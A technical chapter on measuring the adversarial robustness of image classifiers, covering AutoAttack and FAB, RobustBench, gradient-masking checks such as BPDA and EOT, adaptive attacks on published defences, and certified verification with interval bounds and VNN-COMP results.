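### FAB and the smallest successful change

The Boundary Attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and a white-box attacker can do this far more efficiently. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, call their method FAB. It treats the boundary between the correct class and each wrong class as flat and estimates how far away it is. For L∞ changes the estimate is

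distance ≈ (correct logit − wrong logit) / (sum of the absolute slopes of that difference)

For a linear classifier this is exact, except where pixels reach black or white. The cat-and-dog classifier from the beginning had 3,072 weights of size 0.01, so their sizes sum to 30.72, and the cat image scored 0.5. The smallest change that flips the label is therefore 0.5/30.72 ≈ 0.016 per pixel value, or just over four brightness levels.

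In a deep network the boundary curves, so FAB repeats the estimate:

1. Estimate the distance to each wrong class from the current image and choose the nearest.
2. Find the point on that flat boundary closest to the current image, and the point closest to the original image.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two points, going slightly too far in order to cross the real boundary.
4. If the label is now wrong, record the image if it is the closest error so far. Then move a tenth of the way back towards the original and continue.

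At the end, FAB uses three more forward passes to search the line between the original and the closest error it found. The attack has no step size to tune, and as with the DLR loss, inflated logits don't affect it because their scale cancels out. But it still depends on useful gradients. On the model with the jumping output, FAB found no errors and left the accuracy at 79.28%.

Like other minimum-norm attacks, FAB produces a curve of accuracy against ε in one run. The curve is more useful than a single figure when the budget is undecided or when the ranking of the models might change with the budget. *Evaluating the Evaluators* adds that an attack can do well at one ε and poorly at another, so comparing attacks at a single budget can also be misleading. It warns against comparing models by the area under the curve, since that area depends on the clean accuracy at which each curve starts.

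When a robustness claim covers a single perturbation budget, an attack designed for that budget is usually a better choice than one that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. Croce and Hein ran both types on 25 CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255. Targeted Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than targeted FAB, a smallest-perturbation attack, on 20 of them, usually by less than a percentage point. FAB was stronger on four, so it is worth running both.

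### What AutoAttack runs, and what it costs

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, targeted FAB and Square Attack. The two targeted attacks each aim at nine wrong classes. Croce and Hein chose the targeted version of FAB partly because the untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at every step, which is impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

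An image fails if any of AutoAttack's four attacks succeeds. The settings are the same for every model, so two testers should get nearly the same result, and neither has to know how to tune an attack.

A tester can also estimate the required compute from the settings. Each Auto-PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, each FAB step takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and each Square Attack query takes one forward pass.

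| Attack | Runs × steps | Forward passes per image | Backward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 × 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 × 100 | 900 | 900 |
| Targeted FAB | 9 × 100 | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 1 × 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 7,827 | 1,900 |

A common rule of thumb is that a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass. On that assumption, testing one image takes as long as classifying about 11,600 images, and Square Attack accounts for 43% of that time.

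Only an image that survives every attack needs the full amount of computation, because the software passes an image to the next attack only if the earlier ones have failed on it. A demonstration in the RobustBench software, which Croce and colleagues maintain, uses 50 images and two of the four attacks. The classifier labelled 46 images correctly. The first attack changed the labels of 19, so the second had to try only the remaining 27, and it changed the label of one. Robust accuracy was therefore 26 out of 50, or 52%. The same model scores 59.53% in the full test, which shows how imprecise an estimate from 50 images can be.

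### Forty-nine published models

In Croce and Hein's 2020 re-test, all but one model scored below its published robust accuracy. The re-test included 49 deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input. Of these, 13 fell by more than 10 percentage points, including eight that fell by more than 30. Small differences mean little because some of the original papers had tested only part of the test set, but this cannot explain gaps of 30 points.

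For the one exception, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 52.84%, compared with 52.81% in the original paper. The original evaluation used PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, so careful testers could get accurate results before AutoAttack existed, but they needed much more computation. Several of the other papers had claimed to improve on the network of Mądry and colleagues, which scored 44.04% in this study, but their networks scored well below that.

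One of these was a CIFAR-10 model that Zhang and Xu presented in 2020. Its clean accuracy was 90.25%, and its published robust accuracy was 68.7% at 8/255. The test set has 10,000 images, so each percentage point is 100 images.

| Test | Robust accuracy | Images still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 71.40% | 7,140 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 37.54% | 3,754 |
| Targeted FAB | 38.99% | 3,899 |
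| Square Attack | 66.88% | 6,688 |
| All four combined | 36.45% | 3,645 |

Testing with only the cross-entropy attack would have seemed to confirm the published result. Robust accuracy under Square Attack was only slightly lower. The two targeted attacks showed that the model was little more than half as robust as its developers had reported.

The combined figure is lower than any of the four because the attacks succeed on different images. Targeted Auto-PGD failed on 3,754 images, and at least one of the other attacks succeeded on 109 of those. The average of the four results, 53.7%, is not useful because an attacker needs only one method that works.

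The counts also give a more realistic estimate of the computation needed to test this model. The first attack runs on 9,025 images, the second on 7,140, and the last two on at most 3,754 each. That averages at most about 3,300 forward and 1,070 backward passes per test image, a little under half the maximum, though a more robust model would take longer to test.

Targeted Auto-PGD was the most dependable of AutoAttack's four attacks across all 49 models. Its robust accuracy figure was never more than 12 points above that of the best single attack. For cross-entropy Auto-PGD and Square Attack, the gap was nearly 90 points each on at least one model, and for FAB it was 59 points on another. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

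### RobustBench

RobustBench grew out of a leaderboard for AutoAttack results and has replaced it. It ranks models and lets anyone download many of them, so a tester can check a published figure or use a known model to check that an attack is working. The model list in Croce and colleagues' RobustBench software has four tracks for adversarial perturbations and separate tables for common corruptions such as fog.

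| Track | Budget | Robust models listed | Highest robust accuracy | Year of that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | 75 | 73.71% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 20 | 84.97% | 2023 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 8/255 | 38 | 42.66% | 2023 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 4/255 | 29 | 59.68% | 2023 |

The tracks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also include an ordinarily trained model for comparison, which scores 0.00% in all three.

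The newest dated entry on the software's list is from September 2024. When Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, checked the project in August 2025, the code had last changed on 31 March. The leaderboard website may have newer entries, but a developer who wants to know the best current result should also search recent papers.

RobustBench accepts only models that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness when classifying an image, and do not solve an optimisation problem for each input. Models that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust. The rules make a standard test more reliable, but a high AutoAttack score is weaker evidence of robustness for a model that RobustBench would exclude. AutoAttack's developers added automatic warnings in September 2021 for models that may not suit the standard version, according to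 the project notes on Ecosyste.ms.

Randomised classifiers need a modified test. Croce and Hein (2020) averaged the gradient over 20 calculations at each Auto-PGD step and made Square Attack keep a change only if it helped on average over 20 queries. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that new randomness can undo its effect. Habibi and colleagues used AutoAttack's version for randomised models, also with 20 samples, and measured 76.63% for their oscillator network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This is higher than the top entry in the table, but the two figures come from different tests, and Habibi and colleagues cite leaderboard results only as context.

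Developers can also tune their models to a fixed public test. Someone who tries many designs and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score may have found a weakness in AutoAttack instead of a more robust model. RobustBench therefore invites outsiders to submit results from attacks designed for a particular model.

### Ranking attacks and reducing the cost

Even a well-chosen attack can give a poor result if the software is faulty. *Evaluating the Evaluators* describes AttackBench, a project that compared 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with the same limit on forward and backward passes for each attack. For each network, the researchers plotted robust accuracy against ε for every attack, then took the lowest accuracy at each ε to form a best-known curve. An attack's score depends on the area between its curve and the best-known one, and is 100% when the two coincide.

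On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with the AdvLib library's code and 26% with the ART library's. The researchers attribute such gaps to details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Some other attacks crashed under certain conditions. A report should therefore name the library, its version and the settings as well as the attack. A quick way to catch a faulty installation is to run the attack on a RobustBench model first and compare the result with the published one.

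The ranking covers only gradient attacks and scores them against a curve of the best results from the attacks in the comparison, so they can score highly even if they all miss the same weakness. Auto-PGD was in the leading group on both datasets but took more computation than PDPGD, another attack in that group, especially on ImageNet.

Other researchers try to avoid running the full test on every candidate. Talluri's AUTO-ART software first calculates an index from how well a network's internal features separate the classes, which is about 30 times faster than attacking the network. Ranking models by this index matched AutoAttack's ranking with a Kendall's τ of at least 0.81, meaning that about nine in ten pairs of models came out in the same order. The index has been validated only on convolutional networks, an older type of image model, so its accuracy on newer designs such as vision transformers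 is unknown. A developer with 50 training runs could use it to decide which five to attack in full. It cannot replace the attack on the version due for release, because it does not estimate how many images the model would still classify correctly under attack.

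## Telling a robust classifier from a failed attack

A high robust accuracy can come from a robust classifier or from a failed attack. A CIFAR-10 classifier that Pang and colleagues published in 2020 shows how large the error can be. Its clean accuracy was 93.52%, and its developers reported a robust accuracy of 31.4%. Croce and Hein attacked it at 8/255:

| Attack | Labels still correct |
|---|---|
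| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted DLR | 0.49% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 0.00% |
| Targeted FAB | 0.00% |

A tester who ran only the first attack would have concluded that the classifier loses four points of accuracy under attack, when an attacker can make it fail on every image. The Square Attack result alone was reason for suspicion, because that attack uses only the classifier's scores yet did far better than one with full access to the weights.

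The classifier turns an image into a list of features, and the logit for each class is minus the distance from those features to a fixed target point for that class. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr and colleagues found that the highest logit tended to be near 0 and the others near −200. Gaps this large make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss round to zero. Dividing the logits by a large constant strengthened the attack only slightly, lowering accuracy from 24% to 18%. They then dropped cross-entropy and moved each image's features directly towards the target point of each wrong class in turn, which lowered accuracy to below 0.5%.

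### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

Gradient attacks can fail even though adversarial perturbations exist, because the gradients mislead or vanish. This is called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied masking caused by a defence's design. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were said to withstand white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof of this. Seven relied on masking, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

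A gradient is shattered when it does not exist or is wrong, often because part of the calculation changes in jumps. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, because each exceeds six of the ten thresholds. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and an attacker who follows it can't tell that moving the pixel from 0.69 to 0.71 would change the row.

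To get round this, Athalye and colleagues use the real encoding to calculate the label but replace it with a similar smooth function to calculate the slopes. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The slopes are slightly wrong, but over many steps they are good enough. The method is especially simple when the defence only cleans up the image, for example with JPEG compression. The cleaned image is nearly the same as the original, so the attacker can calculate the slopes as if the cleaning did nothing:

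∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

Here g is the cleaning step and f is the classifier. Using the smooth replacement for the label as well made the attack much weaker or useless.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, a network with thermometer encoding had 50% accuracy under its developers' own attack and 0% under BPDA. A second version, which also had adversarial training, fell from 80% to 30%. In the same study, adversarial training without the encoding scored 47%. The developers had trained the second version against their weaker attack, so it never learned to resist a stronger one. Adding a masking defence to a robust network can therefore make it less robust while raising its measured accuracy under attack.

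Random gradients come from defences that alter the image or the network differently each time, so a gradient from one run may be wrong for the next. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long calculations. If each of 100 stages multiplies the gradient by 0.8, it shrinks to about two ten-billionths of its original size. If each multiplies it by 1.2, it grows about 80-million-fold. PixelDefend has this problem because it uses a second network to rebuild the image before classifying it. Its developers considered an attack through the whole system impractical and claimed 46% accuracy under attack, but BPDA reduced this to 9%.

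An attacker can also search only among images that the cleaning step should leave unchanged. Defense-GAN cleans each image by replacing it with a close match from an image generator. Athalye and colleagues searched the generator's own outputs and found digits that looked like the originals but fooled the classifier. A perfect cleaning step would leave these digits unchanged, but the real one alters them. A separate BPDA attack succeeded 45% of the time, so Defense-GAN was the one defence they defeated only partly.

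### Five checks and the reasons for them

A tester can often detect masking without knowing its cause. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks, most of which compare two attacks. One attack has all of the other's options and more, so it should never do worse.

A many-step attack should cause at least as many errors as a one-step attack, because it could take the same step and stop. If it causes fewer, it is probably stuck, or its steps are so large that it keeps jumping past the errors. The loss on a single image, plotted over the attack's steps, should mostly rise.

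Accuracy should fall as the budget grows, since every change within 4/255 is also within 8/255, and it should eventually reach the level of guessing. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can score above 10% on ten equally common classes. A defence by Verma and Swami, which combines several networks, still had nearly 40% accuracy at that budget. Verma and Swami cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, although the accuracy it showed at 0.5 was impossible.

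Tramèr and colleagues found that the attack had failed because the code applied a chain of exponentials and logarithms to the outputs, which made the gradients numerically unstable. After they removed the unnecessary operations and switched to the Carlini-Wagner loss, accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell from the published 57% to under 20%. It fell below 5% when they targeted each wrong class with five random starts.

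An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation should succeed every time, because the attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. If it fails, the fault must be in the attack or the software.

White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, since someone who has the weights can also run any black-box attack. The tester should compare the results image by image and examine the images that were misclassified only under the black-box attack. Random noise is the crudest attack to compare against, and Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image. A small gap is less alarming than the one in Pang's classifier. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had 88.56% accuracy under Square Attack and 90.57% under Auto-PGD, a gradient attack. Auto-PGD had missed some errors, but the network still classified most images correctly under both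 attacks.

If an attack has run for enough steps, adding more should not lower accuracy further. For a 2019 ensemble of networks, the developers reported 30.4% robust accuracy at ε = 0.02 after running PGD for only ten steps. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 100 steps reduced this to 0.18%, though its changing step size may explain part of the difference. This check misses attacks that fail because the gradient is zero. Such an attack never moves, so doubling its steps changes nothing and it appears to have finished.

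Testers can also check an attack by running the same code on a classifier without the defence. Durgule did this with 20-step PGD on an ordinarily trained Fashion-MNIST network, and the attack changed all 10,000 labels. If an attack fails on an undefended network, the tester should fix the attack before using it on anything else.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attack beats PGD | PGD is stuck or overshooting | Plot the loss at each step; try smaller steps and more random starts |
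| Accuracy stays flat or rises with a larger budget | Zero or misleading gradients | Count the zeros in the gradient; switch to the Carlini-Wagner or DLR loss |
| Accuracy is above chance at an L∞ budget of 0.5 | Masking or unstable arithmetic | Remove unnecessary final operations and attack the logits |
| Unlimited attack fails | Faulty attack or software | Run the same code on an undefended classifier |
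| Black-box attack or random noise beats the white-box attack | Masking | Examine the images that only the black-box attack breaks; try BPDA |
| Doubling the steps lowers accuracy | The attack had not finished | Keep doubling until accuracy settles |
| The same image gets different labels | Randomness in the classifier | Fix the randomness, attack, then restore it and average the gradients |

These checks can expose a weak attack, but passing them does not prove that an attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues warn that some useless defences would probably pass the whole list, and that some of the strongest defences of the time did not.

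### Averaging over a classifier's randomness

Against a randomised classifier, the attacker needs a change that works for most random draws. Athalye and colleagues calculate the gradient for several draws and follow the average, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

∇E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

Each tᵢ is a fresh random transformation, and n is the number of draws. Suppose f is the loss and five draws give slopes of 3, −2, −4, 1 and −3 for one pixel. The average is −1, so the attacker should lower the pixel's value, though an attacker who used only the first draw would raise it.

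One defence in the 2018 study resized each ImageNet photograph to between 299 and 330 pixels across, then placed it at random in a 331-pixel frame, giving 12,528 combinations. An attacker only needs a sample of these, although the defence's developers considered an attack over many of them computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged over random draws and lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

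For a randomised classifier, Carlini and colleagues advise first fixing the randomness to a single draw. If the attack still fails, something other than randomness is blocking it, and averaging over draws will not help. Once the attack works, the tester can restore the randomness gradually and watch the success rate fall. Gradient-free attacks tend to do badly on randomised classifiers, so a weak result from one is little evidence of robustness.

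Evaluators must also specify in the threat model how many times the attacker may submit the same image. If an altered image fools the classifier 30% of the time, the classifier will usually pass a single trial, but an attacker with ten independent tries has a 97% chance of success. Some classifiers fail this way even without an attack, including one that misclassified unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time when Tramèr and colleagues submitted them repeatedly.

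### Attacks designed for one defence

A tester using BPDA or EOT still has to work out where a particular defence is weak. An adaptive attack is one the tester designs after the defence is complete, using everything known about it and staying within the threat model. Almost no developers tested their defences this way in 2017. By 2020 nearly all did, but many reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own.

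Tramèr and colleagues selected 13 defences from leading conferences and got past all of them, although most of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. The researchers chose the defences to cover different ideas, so the result does not show that every published defence fails. But they reported on every defence they had selected, and the developers of all but one confirmed that the attacks worked. (The developers of the remaining defence did not reply.)

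Each attack was developed by reading the defence's paper and code, noting where the defence might fail, choosing a loss, running the attack, and revising it according to what went wrong. The final attacks were simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. For example, one classifier combined three networks and four scoring terms, but only one term differed much between classes. Attacking that term alone lowered accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

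The choice of loss often mattered most. One defence adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the logits shift too much. This catches ordinary attacks because PGD makes the classifier overconfident in the wrong label, while attacks that seek the smallest change stop so close to the decision boundary that noise can flip the label back. The developers had already tested it against PGD with EOT, and claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks at 8/255.

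Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image from another class and altered the attacked image until its logits matched those of the ordinary one. The classifier was wrong every time, and the defence detected only 17% of the altered images. Its more compute-intensive version, with ten kinds of noise, detected 10%. Averaging the logit-matching loss over the noise, as EOT does, reduced detection to zero. EOT had achieved little in the original test because it averaged the wrong loss.

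Another of the 13 defences keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Its developers designed it to make gradients useless, and the output jumps after tiny changes to the image. At each of 100 steps, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slope over 20,000 random points around the image, which smooths out the jumps. For an adversarially trained network with this defence, accuracy under attack fell from a published 50.0% to 0.16%. The attack takes two million evaluations per image, but a real attacker may need only one image.

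### Defences that clean the image first

Newer cleaning defences usually rely on diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. The defence adds noise to the incoming image to mask the attacker's changes, uses the model to remove the noise, and passes the result to the classifier. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes later versions that guide the cleaning with the classifier's confidence or train the cleaning model further on an adversarial loss.

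Standard AutoAttack is poorly suited to defences that clean images with a diffusion model, and can overrate them, because the noise makes the gradients random and the many denoising steps form a very deep calculation. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that earlier tests had used incorrect gradients through the diffusion steps and too few random draws. With both corrected, robustness collapsed, even for versions that clean the image several times and take a majority vote on the label. A second group independently reached the same conclusion. Talluri proposes at least 50 draws per test. A robustness figure for such a defence means little unless the tester states the number of draws and how they calculated the gradients.

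An older defence called JEM shows how much credit a cleaning step can wrongly receive. It adjusts the image in a number of small random steps before classifying it. Croce and Hein compared three versions on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, estimating the published figures from the developers' tables:

| Cleaning steps | Published robust accuracy | Croce and Hein |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 6.36% |
| 1 | 41.8% | 8.15% |
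| 10 | 47.6% | 9.92% |

Ten cleaning steps add about 28 points in the published figures but less than four in the re-test. Croce and Hein prepared their images using the version without cleaning and reused them on the other two versions, so an attack aimed directly at the cleaning might reduce the benefit further.

Dou and colleagues defend classifiers with a model that divides an image into patches, hides some, and reconstructs them from the visible ones. Adversarial perturbations disturb the model's attention weights, which set how much each visible patch contributes to reconstructing a hidden one. The defence adjusts the image to reduce this disturbance. The researchers report better results than earlier methods on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and say they used adaptive attacks.

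An outside tester would still want to try an attack that fools the classifier while keeping the attention weights nearly unchanged, much as the logit-matching attack evaded the noise detector. The defence also solves an optimisation problem for each image, which RobustBench's rules do not allow.

### Masking after adversarial training

Adversarial training is less prone to masking than most defences. In the 2018 study, the two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the robustness claims of either. But Talluri reports that in 2025 Li and colleagues found masking in networks trained with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training. TRADES minimises the error on unaltered images plus β times a measure of how much the predictions change under attack. Masking appeared under certain settings of β, the learning rate and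 the batch size (the number of images in each training update). A developer who tries many settings and keeps the one with the best PGD result could easily select a masked network by accident.

Li and colleagues looked for masking with the first-order stationarity condition, which measures how much further the loss could rise within the budget if the slopes at the attack's final point stayed the same. In the earlier two-feature example, where the attack tries to lower the score s, the second PGD step ended at (0.30, 0.55) with slopes of 5.5 and −1. The first feature had reached its lower limit, but the second could still rise by 0.15, which would lower s by the same amount. After the third step, neither feature could move in a direction that would lower s, so the value was zero. A large value at the end of a run means the attack stopped too early. But a zero gradient also gives a value of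 zero, so the tester should check for zero gradients separately.

Talluri's AUTO-ART software uses this condition to screen networks before the compute-intensive attacks. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations the software flagged did have masking. This figure does not measure how many masked networks the software missed, which would go on to release.

Other features of a PGD run, such as its loss curve, are harder to interpret. Two adversarially trained networks in Durgule's study had similar loss curves under attacks at ε = 0.1, which is unsurprising because their robust accuracies at that ε were 72.98% and 75.26%. At ε = 0.2, their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%.

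Durgule measured how closely the directions of successive gradients agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Early in the attack, the average was 0.76 for the network that failed at ε = 0.2 and 0.20 for the one that held up. Unsteady gradients therefore don't prove masking, at least in this small network on one dataset. Durgule finds it more useful to record the step at which each label first changes. If labels are still changing near the last step, a tester should run the attack for longer.

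### Making adaptive tests repeatable

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". This is awkward for auditors and standards bodies, because a test that depends on an expert's ingenuity may give different results with different experts. A developer might reasonably object to a release requirement that nobody can specify in advance.

The objection is right about the search for errors but much weaker for the errors found. Once an attacker has found an adversarial image, anyone can measure its distance from the original and run the classifier on it (many times, if the classifier is randomised). If two experts find different errors, they can combine them to get a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than either had alone.

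A standard can also set most of the conditions for the search by requiring a written threat model, a minimum set of attacks, the checks in the table above, a set number of days for testers who did not build the defence, and a record of what they tried. It should require working code and the exact model weights, so that testers do not have to rebuild the defence. According to Carlini and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as evaluating them.

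Fixed attacks are a sensible start. Croce and Hein note that even developers who tried to follow the published guidelines often got poor results, because the guidelines leave the tuning to the tester. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Pang's classifier to 0% without knowledge of its design. It was less effective against the defence that keeps only the largest values, leaving 18.50% accuracy on one network, while the adaptive attack left 0.16% on another. Fixed attacks also become outdated, and Talluri cites a newer attack that was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

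AI agents may be able to do part of the expert's work. Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark, led by Nicholas Carlini, in which agents tried to break defences on their own. One agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of defences in real research code, and another succeeded on 54% and 21%. Coding agents have improved considerably since then, so current ones would probably do better. A developer could run one before hiring specialists, and any adversarial image it found would be as easy to verify as an expert's.

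## Proving a minimum level of robustness

When an attack fails on an image, a different attack might still succeed, but a mathematical proof can rule this out. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a program called a verifier proves that the classifier gives the correct label under every change within the budget. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because some images without a proof may also be robust, and it can be reported alongside the upper bound from attacks.

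The two bounds can be very close. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 0.3 on an MNIST classifier that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, and whose certified accuracy was already known.

| Result | Images out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Correct without an attack | 9,838 |
| Correct under AutoAttack | 9,396 |
| Proved correct for every permitted change | 9,332 |

The true robust accuracy therefore lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, with only 64 images undecided. A stronger attack might break some of those 64, but if the verifier is sound, no attack within this budget can break the 9,332 proven robust. The developers had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack. The proofs alone could not have shown that this figure was too high, because they give only a lower bound, so a tester needs both proofs and attacks.

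*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports certified accuracy alongside accuracy under AutoAttack and notes that the second can never be lower than the first. If a tester finds a lower value, either the verifier is faulty or the attack exceeded the perturbation budget.

The bracket is this narrow because the developers trained the network to be easy to verify. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that ordinary adversarial training makes networks much harder to attack but gives no certifiable guarantee.

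### Pushing an interval through a layer

The simplest proof method is interval bound propagation. It replaces each pixel value with the range the attacker can reach, then works out the range of every neuron from the ranges in the layer before. Take a network with two inputs, both 0.5, and a budget of ε = 0.1, so that x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The network has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

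h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.95)

margin = h₁ − h₂

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit, so the classifier labels the input correctly when the margin is positive. The margin on the original input is 0.45.

The lowest value of 2x₁ − x₂ comes from the lowest x₁ and the highest x₂, which gives 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The highest is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. For the second neuron, the sum ranges from −0.15 to 0.25, and ReLU cuts this to a range from 0 to 0.25. The lowest margin is then 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, which is negative, so the method cannot prove that the label is safe.

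No permitted input gets the wrong label, because the true lowest margin is 0.15, at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.6. The interval calculation paired h₁ = 0.2, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with h₂ = 0.25, which requires x₁ = 0.6, and no single input can have both values.

Each additional layer adds errors of this kind, because the method treats each neuron as if it could reach its extremes independently of the others. If the absolute values of the weights leading into each neuron add up to 2, the computed ranges can double at every layer and be 128 times as wide after seven. The real ranges usually grow more slowly, since many of the changes cancel.

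Developers can reduce the problem by training the network on the worst loss that the intervals allow, which favours weights that keep the ranges narrow. Kaulen and colleagues call it perhaps surprising that training with such loose bounds currently gives the best results. The recent method MTL-IBP uses a weighted sum of this loss and the loss that PGD finds. Networks trained this way generally have much lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones.

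### Tighter bounds and splitting into cases

Better verifiers keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. In the example, h₁ is always 2x₁ − x₂, because that expression never becomes negative. The graph of h₂ bends at zero, but it stays below a straight line joining the two ends of its range, so h₂ is at most 0.625 · (x₁ + x₂ − 0.8). Subtracting this from h₁ gives

margin ≥ 1.375x₁ − 1.625x₂ + 0.5

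which is never below 0.075. That is enough to prove the label.

When linear bounds fail, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases. Here the cases are h₂ switched off and h₂ on. If h₂ is off, the margin equals h₁, which is at least 0.2. If h₂ is on, the margin is x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.95, which is at least 0.15.

| Method | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.05 |
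| Linear bounds | 0.075 |
| Splitting on h₂ | 0.15, the exact minimum |

The verifier drops a case as soon as its bound is positive and splits the remaining ones again. It also searches for an input that causes an error, which would prove that the classifier is not robust on that image. With unlimited time, this procedure can determine whether a ReLU network is robust on any given image. But each neuron that the attacker can switch on or off may double the number of cases, and 30 such neurons could produce over a billion. The number of these neurons grows with the perturbation budget.

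Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP. A leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. (TinyImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels.)

| Data and L∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
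|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%, and the standard network's is between 66.04% and 72.62%, depending on how many of the undecided images are robust. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though its proven minimum is almost six points lower. Checking its undecided images alone took about 1.4 million seconds, or nearly 17 days if one machine had checked them one after another.

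The results at 8/255 fall short of the best certified results at that budget, which come from Lipschitz-based methods, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). These methods limit how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes, so a large enough margin between the top class and the others is enough to prove that a prediction is robust.

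### What the verification competitions found

The annual competition gives verifiers the same networks, time limits and equally priced hardware. α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which a two-person team built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

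The entry SuperSimple runs PGD and then tries linear bounds, without splitting into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. Its lack of a graphics processor may explain part of the gap, but most of the difficulty evidently lies in proving robustness rather than finding counterexamples.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, though some of these problems let the attacker change only a single pixel. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, it solved 123 of 200 problems with perturbations of up to 1/255. The organisers had removed the easy cases from the transformer benchmark, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

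Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. The competition penalises a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT, which came tenth overall, received full marks for reporting proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This could be a real advance or an undetected bug, because the benchmark's creators had filtered out images with known adversarial examples and warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers.

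Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round numbers, so a proven guarantee may not hold in use. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe counterexamples that fooled a network on one machine but not on another because the two rounded differently. A developer should therefore attack the certified images on the hardware and at the numerical precision planned for release.

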